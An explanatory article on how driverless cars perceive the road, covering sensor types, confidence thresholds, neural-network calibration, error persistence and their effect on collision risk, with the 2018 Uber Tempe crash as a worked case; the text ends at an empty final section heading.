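# Sensor redundancy and probabilistic perception: why a small error rate still matters for autonomous vehicles

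## How does a driverless car perceive the road?

In a driverless car, or autonomous vehicle, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides this work into sensing the car's surroundings, planning how to respond, and acting through the steering, throttle and brakes. The sensing part, which engineers usually call perception, turns raw measurements into a description of the street that includes the position and speed of each object, such as a van or a cyclist. The planning software uses only this description and a stored map.

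Most driverless cars sense the road with cameras, lidar and radar. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars on its sixth-generation vehicles, with overlapping views out to 500 metres.

### The three sensors

A camera records light from the scene on a grid of pixels. It is the only one of the three sensors that registers colour, so only it can tell a red traffic light from a green one. Each pixel records the direction the light came from but not the distance, so an 85-centimetre toddler 25 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 50 metres. Software must estimate distance, either from learned cues such as the usual size of objects or by comparing images from two cameras mounted side by side. With two cameras, the distance is *fB/d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the object's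 shift between the two images in pixels. If *f* = 2,000 and *B* = 0.3 metres, an object at 50 metres shifts by 12 pixels and one at 100 metres by 6. A one-pixel error in *d* therefore puts the distance off by about 4 metres at 50 metres and by 14 to 20 metres at 100.

Cameras also depend on the light they get. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) lists glare, a low sun, condensation on the lens, raindrops and the loss of contrast in fog. Better hardware helps. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera that picks out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into it, though this is the company's own account of its product. Waymo also says it uses lidar and radar to cover for the cameras when their view is poor.

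A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. The distance to an object is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond. Each echo becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and a full sweep produces a "point cloud". Lidar works by day or night because it supplies its own light. Fog, rain and snow scatter and weaken the pulses, dark surfaces can absorb them, and mud on the sensor's window blocks them.

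The point cloud also thins with distance, because the beams leave at fixed angles and spread apart. If neighbouring beams are separated by 0.2 degrees, they are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall then returns about 28 points at 50 metres and 7 at 100 metres. Those seven points could come from either a person or a post.

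Radar does the same with radio waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fog and darkness with little loss. It also measures speed directly, using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when a wave bounces off something moving towards or away from the sensor. Sideways motion causes no such change, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, so a pedestrian crossing straight ahead of the car has nearly the same Doppler reading as a lamp post.

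Radar captures shape poorly. Its angular resolution can be 100 times lower than that of cameras and lidar horizontally and 2,000 times lower vertically, according to *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025). The newer "4D" radars, which also resolve height, narrow the gap, but Wu and colleagues still describe their returns as sparse and sometimes false, missing or unstable. Because of its poor vertical resolution, radar cannot easily tell a stopped car from a steel bridge over the road, since both return strong, motionless echoes. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, explain that manufacturers of driver-assistance systems therefore often discard echoes from things that have never moved, to keep the car from braking for bridges. Even so, in one set of road data they cite, two of ten automatic braking events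 were triggered by overhead structures and two more by a plastic container and a metal plate lying on the road.

Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, rate typical devices like this:

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements per second | 30–60 | 10–20 | 10–30 |
| Distance | moderate | very high | high |
| Speed of other objects | no | limited | very high |
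| Night | poor | very good | very good |
| Rain, fog, snow | poor | poor | very good |
| Telling what an object is | very high | moderate | low |

### From raw data to a list of objects

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was under software control, with a human operator in the driver's seat, and had been approaching her at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct what the software did. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually complete account of how a perception system processed one pedestrian. The system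 was experimental and Uber later changed it, but it worked in the usual stages.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact.

Software receives sensor data in frames, each a complete set of measurements from one sensor at one moment, such as a single camera image or lidar sweep. Neural networks, programs whose numerical settings come from training on labelled examples, turn the frames into a list of objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes this list as the core of the "world model" that perception passes to planning. Each entry typically contains an object's class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle), position and size, and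 a confidence between 0 and 1.

The confidence is almost never exactly 1, partly because of how the network calculates it. The final layer reduces the evidence to one raw score *z*, which can be any number, and a standard formula, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), converts that score to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 6.2 becomes 0.998. Larger scores bring *p* closer to 1, but no finite score makes it exactly 1.

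The formula sets only the form of the answer, and the uncertainty comes from the data. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 small clusters of lidar points that look alike, 998 from people and two from posts. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the total penalty for these clusters is lowest when the network gives each one a 0.998 probability of being a person. An output of 1 would imply that the points are enough to tell the people from the posts, which they are not.

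Training data also contains few or no examples of some situations. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues note that road datasets rarely capture critical cases, such as pedestrians crossing in low light. In such cases the network extrapolates from similar scenes, and its confidence score may be well off. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that prove right.

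### The threshold: misses and ghosts

The software may assign a confidence of 0.6 to a possible pedestrian, but at some point it has to treat each object as present or absent. The simplest way to decide is to keep every candidate whose confidence is above a set threshold and drop the rest.

Suppose a system scores five candidates in one frame: a pedestrian on the kerb at 0.97, a cyclist at 0.91, a reflection in a shop window at 0.55, a pedestrian half hidden behind a van at 0.42, and a bush at 0.30. With the threshold at 0.5, the system fails to report the half-hidden pedestrian, which is a miss, or false negative. It also reports the reflection as a real object, which is a ghost, or false positive. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 fixes the miss but not the ghost, and lowering it to 0.25 adds the bush as a second ghost. Raising it to 0.6 removes the reflection, but the system still misses the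 half-hidden pedestrian. No threshold gets all five right, because the half-hidden pedestrian scores lower than the reflection.

Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the system needs scores that separate real objects from false ones more clearly, which it can get through better training, better data or a second sensor that measures something different.

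A driverless car should not accept unlimited false detections to avoid one miss, because braking hard for nothing on an open road can cause the driver behind to run into it. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not blame false detections for these, so they show only that rear-end crashes were the most common kind. Makers of ordinary emergency-braking systems face the same trade-off. *Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Performance Variability with Partial Overlap Targets* (2024) describes how hard it is to distinguish a car stopped at the roadside from harmless roadside structures without setting off needless alarms. Discarding radar echoes from stationary objects is a crude solution because it also makes the system miss real obstacles.

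Radar processing also applies a threshold before the network receives the data. It discards echoes below a set strength before it produces its points, as Wu and colleagues explain. Pedestrians reflect radio waves far more weakly than cars do, so a faint echo from a pedestrian may never reach the network.

### Tracking, planning and braking

Tracking links the objects detected in one frame to those detected in the next. For each object, the software predicts where it should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that spot, and adds it to the object's history, or track, which gives its direction and speed. Tracking also corrects brief errors. If a pedestrian goes undetected in one frame, the software can carry her track forward until she reappears, and it can ignore a false detection that appears in only one frame. These corrections take time. A rule that accepts an object only after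 three frames adds a delay of up to 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second, or 6 metres at the speed of the Tempe car. Tracking also fails to correct errors that persist. Scholtes and Eckstein describe guard-rail posts whose repeated echoes can look, frame after frame, like an object travelling alongside at the car's own speed.

In Tempe, the system detected the woman but failed to track her consistently. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history. It first classed her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "other" and "vehicle". It classed her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as "other" at 1.5 seconds, and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. The software predicted no movement for objects classed as "other", and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Its predictions therefore alternated between her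 standing still and her travelling along the next lane, while she was walking across the road into the car's path.

The system reported an object, so by the definitions above this was not a miss. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about whether an object exists, about its class, and about its state, meaning its position and speed. Here the wrong class made the estimated state wrong.

Planning software takes the tracks, predicts where each object will go, and chooses a path for the car. Uber's software first placed the woman fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared every second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, more time than remained. Because it was concerned about false alarms, Uber had also added a one-second pause before any emergency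 braking, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and began a plan for gradual slowing. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing one. Uber's software had switched off the factory braking system of Volvo, which built the car. Volvo later simulated that system, assuming perfect sensors, and it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the others.

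Current systems separate these stages less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both a list of objects and a richer numerical summary of the scene. Another network uses these to predict behaviour and propose paths, and a separate layer in the car checks each path before the car follows it. This design can pass an uncertain score such as 0.42 through more stages before resolving it, but the car must still eventually decide whether to brake.

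### One wrong prediction in 500

Suppose a detector makes one prediction per object per frame, with a per-prediction error rate of 0.2 percent, or one in 500. If it follows a single pedestrian using a lidar that delivers ten frames a second, it makes 500 predictions in 50 seconds, and on average one of them is wrong.

An error rate doesn't distinguish missed objects from false detections, or isolated errors from consecutive ones. Tracking can bridge one lost frame. But if twenty frames in a row are lost, a pedestrian is missing from the car's list of objects for two seconds, during which a car at the speed of the Tempe car travels 40 metres.

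## Does 99.8 percent confidence mean one error in 500 predictions?

A confidence of 99.8 percent means one error in 500 predictions only if engineers have checked that the network's scores match how often it is right, and only on roads like those where they checked. The confidence is the network's own score for a single prediction. Engineers measure a per-prediction error rate of 0.2 percent by comparing thousands of predictions with what was really on the road.

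Two detectors with accurate confidence scores can have the same error rate but differ in how well their scores identify likely errors. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 predictions, 9,900 with a confidence of 0.9995 and 100 with a confidence of 0.85. If the scores are accurate, about 5 predictions in the larger group and 15 in the smaller one are wrong. That makes 20 errors, or one in 500, although no prediction had a score of 0.998. Three-quarters of the errors are among the 100 low-confidence predictions, so a car that slows down for those guards against most of the errors. Another detector might give all 10,000 predictions a score of 0.998 and also get 20 wrong, but its scores would not help the car identify which predictions were more likely to be wrong.

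### Calibration and how to measure it

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *p*, a share *p* of the predictions made with that confidence is correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions and differs from accuracy. A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless, for example if it gives every object a score of 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time.

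An object detector's prediction usually counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the cut-off is often 0.5. *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, by Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, shows two detections in one street image with overlaps of 0.74 and 0.48. The first counts as correct and the second as a false detection, although there is a real car in both places.

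The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |share correctᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of predictions in bin *i* and *n* is the total. An invented detector with 10,000 detections might give these figures:

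| Confidence range | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.030 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.060 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.070 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 9,000 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.008 |

The ECE is 0.01 × 0.030 + 0.02 × 0.060 + 0.07 × 0.070 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.0136. An average gap of 1.4 percentage points is a good result for a detector. But in the bottom row, the confidence implies 18 errors among 9,000 detections and there are 90, so the detector is wrong once in 100 times instead of the implied once in 500. ECE measures the gap in percentage points, and near certainty a gap of less than one point can mean five times as many errors as the confidence implies.

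The result also depends on the bins, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). If half the detections in a bin are overconfident and half are underconfident by the same amount, the gap for that bin is zero. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a well-trained network puts most of its predictions in the highest bins, so the lower ones barely affect the total. The paper addresses this by drawing the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions.

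### Temperature scaling

The most common fix corrects the network's scores without changing the network. Engineers run the trained network on labelled examples that it did not see in training and collect the raw scores *z*. They then choose a single number *T*, the temperature, that makes the true labels most probable under the formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*/*T*)). The car uses that *T* for every prediction. A value above 1 moves every *p* towards 0.5, and a value below 1 moves it towards 0 or 1.

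For the detector in the table, the best temperature is about 1.35. It lowers the confidence for a raw score of 6.2 from 0.998 to 0.990, which matches the share of those detections that are correct. It lowers 0.70 to 0.65, close to the true 0.63, and leaves 0.50 unchanged, though the true share there is 0.44. It raises 0.30 to 0.35, further from the true 0.27. The ECE still falls from 0.0136 to about 0.0035 because the high-confidence detections dominate the sum. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) addresses this unevenness by varying the temperature with the rank of each prediction's confidence.

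Temperature scaling divides every score by the same temperature, so it never changes their order. A half-hidden pedestrian scored at 0.42 still ranks below a reflection scored at 0.55, so temperature scaling cannot help the system tell them apart.

### What researchers have found in real networks

Guo and colleagues brought temperature scaling into wide use after finding that the networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but also overconfident. On most of their image and text collections, the ECE was between 4 and 10 percent. A 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.5 percent, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.3 percent. They suggest that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training penalty by raising its confidence, and that large networks have the capacity to keep doing so. Later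 networks did somewhat better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were only slightly overconfident on data like their training data, and more overconfident as the data became less similar to it.

Object detectors vary widely in calibration. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three detectors from the widely used YOLO family had an ECE below 0.022 in every condition. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, ranged from 0.20 to 0.28, and the transformer-based DETR ranged from 0.44 to 0.58.

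The design may not be the main reason. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors in much the same way, and their DETR found objects far less accurately than the YOLO models even in clear weather. Kuzucu and colleagues trained a detector from the DETR family four times longer on larger street images, and its calibration error dropped from 13.8 to 2.9 percentage points.

Even the smallest average gap reported by Mahin and colleagues, 0.0125, is about six times the 0.002 error rate implied by a score of 0.998, so it can't confirm that such a score means one error in 500. This also affects sensor fusion, because software that weighs a camera's 0.998 against a radar's 0.6 will give the camera too much weight if the camera's score is inflated.

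### Noisy data and unfamiliar situations

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are ambiguous or because the network's training has gaps. The first kind, called aleatoric uncertainty, arises, for example, when people and posts produce similar lidar clusters. More training examples of the same kind would not help, but a closer view or another sensor might. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty. A network that has seen no overturned lorries may misjudge one in plain view, and more examples would help.

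A confidence score reflects uncertainty from ambiguous sensor data reasonably well, but it handles uncertainty from unfamiliar conditions badly because the network can only extrapolate from what it has seen. Temperature scaling corrects the scale of the scores on familiar data, but it does not fix this problem. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that a calibrated network can remain confidently wrong when conditions change.

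Engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The networks tend to agree where the training data was sufficient to determine the output, and often differ where it was not. If four networks all give a possible pedestrian a score of 0.55, their agreement suggests that the data itself is ambiguous. If they give 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.07, the average is again 0.55, but the spread suggests that the training data was not sufficient to determine how to classify such an object.

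Entropy quantifies the difference by measuring uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even chance. The average score of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.99 bits in both cases. In the first case, none of that entropy comes from disagreement between the scores. In the second, the four scores have an average entropy of only 0.38 bits, and the remaining 0.61 bits come from their disagreement.

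In an ensemble of object detectors, one network may report a box where another reports none. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) counts a missing box as a confidence of 0, so an object found by only one network of four can't get a high average. An ensemble of four needs about four times the computing power of a single network. A less demanding method runs one network several times, switching off a different random part of it on each pass, and compares the results. With either method, networks trained on the same data can share its blind spots, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

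### Why a threshold that works in one place can fail in another

Calibration is measured as an average over a particular mix of conditions. Suppose a detector's predictions at 0.9 are right 95 percent of the time by day and 70 percent at night, and 80 percent of those predictions in the test data come from daytime. The overall share correct is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated at that score. At night, however, 30 percent of these predictions are wrong, three times the 10 percent that the score implies.

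A correction can go wrong in the same way. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed share of correct predictions without reversing the order of any scores. It cut a detector's calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points when fitted on images like the test images, but raised it to 14.2 when fitted on a different image collection.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested the same problem for lidar. For each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, they trained an ensemble of four networks to detect cars and kept only detections that at least three of them reported. They gave each detection two uncertainty scores. The position score rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, and the presence score rises as their average confidence falls. The system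 rejects any detection whose score is above a threshold.

Patel and Jung wanted to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames, below a limit such as 1 percent. They chose the threshold with a procedure called Learn then Test, which starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it tests whether a share above the limit can be ruled out, with a 5 percent chance of error, and it keeps the last threshold before the first failure. Patel and Jung then moved each threshold, unchanged, between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections with their separately trained detectors. For each move they calculated a range for the true share of wrong detections. The threshold passed if the whole range was below the limit and failed if the whole range was above it. Otherwise the result was undecided.

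These statistics assume that the data are independent. Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same spot, so ten frames of one parked car amount to little more than one observation. Patel and Jung therefore ran the analysis twice, first treating each frame as an independent unit and then each continuous recording, which lasts about 20 seconds in nuScenes. To choose a threshold for a 1 percent limit on the error rate, the procedure needs at least 299 units without a single error, because even at a true rate of 1 percent, 299 units would all be error-free about 5 percent of the time. Testing the threshold on other data takes another 368 units. The nuScenes data they used had only 150 recordings, and the KITTI data had only 45.

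When recordings were counted, only 5 of the 240 transfers were conclusive, and all 5 passed at a limit of 10 percent. When frames were counted, 168 were conclusive, but the 5 percent chance of error no longer holds because frames are not independent. At the 10 percent limit, thresholds from near cars failed on far ones and thresholds from clear weather failed in rain, for at least one of the two scores and in at least four of five random divisions of the data. Transfers in the reverse directions always passed. At 1 percent, a position threshold from nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions, and some transfers between near and far cars failed, but none between clear weather and rain did. Thresholds that passed at 1 percent did so by rejecting at least 71 percent of the correct detections. Even when frames were counted, there were too few to choose a threshold for a limit of 0.1 percent.

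The moves that failed had different causes:

| Move | Score | Wrong detections before rejection | Separation of right from wrong (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | position | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | position | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | presence | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | position | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

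At long range, the position score became worse at telling right detections from wrong ones. In rain, the presence score separated them as well as before, but there were more wrong detections and they were spread differently over the frames. As a result, the share of wrong detections rose from 9 to 17 percent despite a threshold meant to keep it under 10 percent. The scale of the position score also differed between datasets. A correct detection typically scored 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a cut-off that suited nuScenes was too lenient for KITTI. Checking only how well the scores separate right from wrong detections would have revealed the long-range problem but missed the other two.

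The exact figures are specific to these detectors. Patel and Jung tested one network design and one class of object, and their nuScenes networks, which had about half the usual training, found only 40 percent of the annotated cars. The rain result does not depend on a weak detector, though, because any fixed threshold lets through more errors when a larger share of the detections is wrong.

### Objects that get no score

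Calibration compares the scores of reported objects with the truth, so it leaves out pedestrians the detector misses, because they have no score. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the calibration error of one YOLO detector improved from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night, even though the share of people it found fell from 55 to 36 percent. The clear and night images came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

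A detector can lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by missing objects. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, varied the confidence threshold of several detectors and found the lowest ECE close to a threshold of 1, where a detector discards all but a few of its safest predictions. They propose averaging the error over real objects instead, with a heavy penalty for any object that no box matches. By that measure, the best threshold for one of the detectors was about 0.3.

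*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on two earlier studies to argue that a change of conditions hurts a detector mainly by making it miss objects, and that recalibration can correct the detector's confidence scores in fog while detection stays worse. Both studies tuned their thresholds on data from familiar conditions, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new ones.

A car also needs to know how likely it is that the road ahead is empty, and ordinary detectors don't give that probability. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) presents one that does. Its network estimates the density of objects at every point of the image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of object centres there, *N*, and the probability that there are none is *e*^(−*N*). When *N* is 0.002, that probability is 99.8 percent.

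On street images from German cities, the calibration error of these probabilities was 0.003 for small test regions, compared with 0.22 for a network of similar design that labels each pixel. When Riedlinger and colleagues derived the same kind of probability from two ordinary detectors, the error was 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Their model found objects less accurately than those detectors. Its training images also came from German cities, so the result does not show whether the probabilities stay well calibrated when conditions change.

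Patel and Jung's limit also covers only wrong detections that the system accepts. Tightening the threshold removes more of these but also discards more real cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit, a minimum share of real objects that must reach the planning software. Engineers would have to test it separately in each condition.

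## How many collisions can a small error rate cause?

A car that follows ten objects at ten frames a second makes 100 predictions a second, or 360,000 an hour. If 0.2 percent of them are wrong, it makes 720 errors an hour, one every five seconds. Nearly all of these must be harmless, or the car could not finish a trip. The number of dangerous errors depends on how long each error lasts and whether the car has to react to something during it.

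### Isolated errors and lasting ones

Suppose for now that all the errors are misses, and that the car has five frames, or half a second, to notice an object in time to brake. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the object in all five is 0.002⁵, or about 3 in 10¹⁴. A car that meets 100 objects an hour that it must brake or steer for would overlook one about every 310 billion hours.

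At the other extreme, the detector picks up each object either in every frame or in none. Its per-prediction error rate can still be 0.2 percent, but it now misses 1 object in 500 entirely. If the car encounters 100 objects an hour, it overlooks one every five hours on average.

To see what happens in between, let *q* be the chance that a miss in one frame continues into the next. The chance of missing all five frames is then 0.002 × *q*⁴:

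| *q* | Chance of missing all five frames | One object overlooked every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (independent) | 3 in 10¹⁴ | 310 billion hours |
| 0.1 | 2 in 10 million | 50,000 hours |
| 0.5 | 1 in 8,000 | 80 hours |
| 0.9 | 1 in 760 | 8 hours |
| 1 (permanent) | 1 in 500 | 5 hours |

The per-prediction error rate is 0.2 percent in every row. Even at *q* = 0.5, where the average miss lasts two frames, the car overlooks objects about four billion times as often as it would if errors were independent.

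Engineers can avoid guessing *q* by assuming the worst, as *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) does. A system that misses an object in every frame also misses it in the frame where detection is easiest, so the chance of missing it throughout can't exceed the chance of missing it in that one frame, however the errors depend on one another. The paper's example is a car driving at constant speed along a single lane with stationary obstacles. If the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 in its best frame, it will average fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres (0.01 × 0.001 per kilometre). If the limit on misses is 1 in 500 instead, the limit on collisions doubles to one per 50,000 kilometres.

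The relevant figure is the miss rate in the best frame, which is often one of the last before the car must brake. An average over all distances can make the detector look worse than it is in that frame, because it includes many faraway objects that the car will have plenty of time to detect.

### Why misses last

Two camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. A pedestrian behind a van in the first frame is usually still behind it in the second, in the same light, so the network applies the same calculation to nearly the same numbers. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that detectors therefore tend to repeat their mistakes, and that tracking software makes errors when it assumes that mistakes in successive frames are independent.

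They give the example of a dark, distant car in the KITTI driving data, which a lidar detector finds for some time, loses for three frames and then finds again. Distance and the car's dark colour are the likely causes. Suppose the tracker was 99.9 percent sure that the car existed, and that the detector misses a real car 5 percent of the time. If misses were independent, three in a row would have a probability of only 0.05³, or 0.000125, for a real car, while a car that does not exist would go undetected for certain. Bayes' rule then gives

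0.999 × 0.000125 / (0.999 × 0.000125 + 0.001) = 0.11,

so the tracker concludes that the car has probably gone. Motro and Ghosh instead give each track a hidden yes-or-no property, whether the detector can currently see the object, which tends to carry over from frame to frame. With that change, the probability that the car exists stays at 0.875 after the three misses. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

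*TRIM* (2026), which presents a warning system for lidar detectors, points out that failures often develop gradually, as something blocks the view, a sensor degrades or the scene gets crowded. The system checks the detector's internal signals over several frames for signs of this.

How long errors persist also varies with conditions, so a single value of *q* is not enough. *The missing link* (2021), a template for arguing that a perception system is safe, requires a separate formula for each condition to relate single-frame errors to dangerous sequences. Its example is a car turning left across traffic. One wrong position estimate for an oncoming vehicle does little harm, but several in a row can produce a wrong speed estimate and cause the car to turn into the vehicle's path. Rain can make such runs of errors more common.

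*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a public driving dataset in which a detector using both camera and lidar missed a car almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds. At ten frames a second, that is about 160 errors from one cause. The paper also counts a detection as a miss if it is more than two metres from the object's true centre, and a planner might have coped with some of those errors.

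### How long a miss has to last to do harm

Tracking software can bridge a short gap in detection, so missed detections become dangerous only when they last long enough for the software to drop the track and for the car to run out of braking distance. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine missed frames in a row, and five more missed frames lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the 14 missed frames take 1.4 seconds.

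Much shorter gaps in detection can matter when the car follows another at speed. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's list of objects for more than 0.4 seconds. On motorways, 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. These crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Stop-and-go traffic led to fewer collisions, but the distance between the vehicles fell below a metre in 34.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent without the errors.

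Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the effects of how often a car detects an object and how long each loss of detection lasts. They ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and made its detection of the vehicle ahead switch on and off at random, using the same kind of two-state process as in the table above. They varied the share of time the vehicle was detected and the average length of each state, up to ten seconds. More frequent detection reduced collisions until the vehicle was detected about 75 percent of the time, after which further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

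That holds for a vehicle in the car's own lane, which the car can slow down for. A pedestrian walking into its path is different, because the software has to predict where she is going. Piazzoni and colleagues made the tracker repeatedly lose a crossing pedestrian and start again, although the detector picked her up in every frame. The car couldn't estimate her speed. As the chance of losing her approached one half, the car failed to brake, much as Uber's car did in Tempe.

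A larger experiment tested persistence separately from the number of errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car crossing a junction through a stream of five vehicles with right of way, in 8,695 runs without added errors and 9,661 with them. Some runs decided at random, about 70 times a second, whether an error was present. Others decided once at the start and kept the result for the whole run. Both groups used the same probabilities, from 1 to 50 percent, so on average they had errors for about the same share of the time. The intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and the permanent ones by 3.9. The difference is smaller than in the table, partly because these error rates were far above 0.2 percent and left the car little time with a clear view in either group.

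### Errors that change what the car does

Even a lasting error is harmless if it concerns a car parked on the far side of the road. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's safety decision, so that the car makes an emergency manoeuvre it didn't need or fails to make one it did (*MTBF Model for AVs*, 2022).

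When one car follows another, three distances determine whether a perception error is safety-relevant: the true gap, the perceived gap and the minimum safe gap that the planning software needs. The safe gap comes from the formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed. A miss is safety-relevant if the true gap is smaller than the safe gap and the perceived gap is larger. If the safe gap is 50 metres and the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, a system that places it at 60 metres makes a safety-relevant error. Placing it at 45 metres is also an error, but not a safety-relevant one, because the perceived gap is still below 50 metres. A vehicle that the system doesn't report counts as infinitely far away.

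Kaul and colleagues measured how many ordinary errors would matter. For each missed object in two public datasets, they calculated the hardest braking the car would have needed during the miss. For each ghost, they calculated the total speed the car would have lost by braking for it. They set the limits for concern at 4 metres per second squared for misses and 2.5 metres per second for ghosts. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors were below these limits, depending on the detector and the type of object.

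The filter still keeps too many misses because it checks only whether two vehicles could physically collide. It ignores lanes, so it includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. On the nuScenes dataset, about 90 percent of the missed cars above the limit were not in the vehicle's path. The fused detector missed 3,865 cars there, 919 of them above the limit. If the 90 percent holds for that detector, about 90 misses remain, or between 2 and 3 percent of all its misses.

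### From errors to collisions

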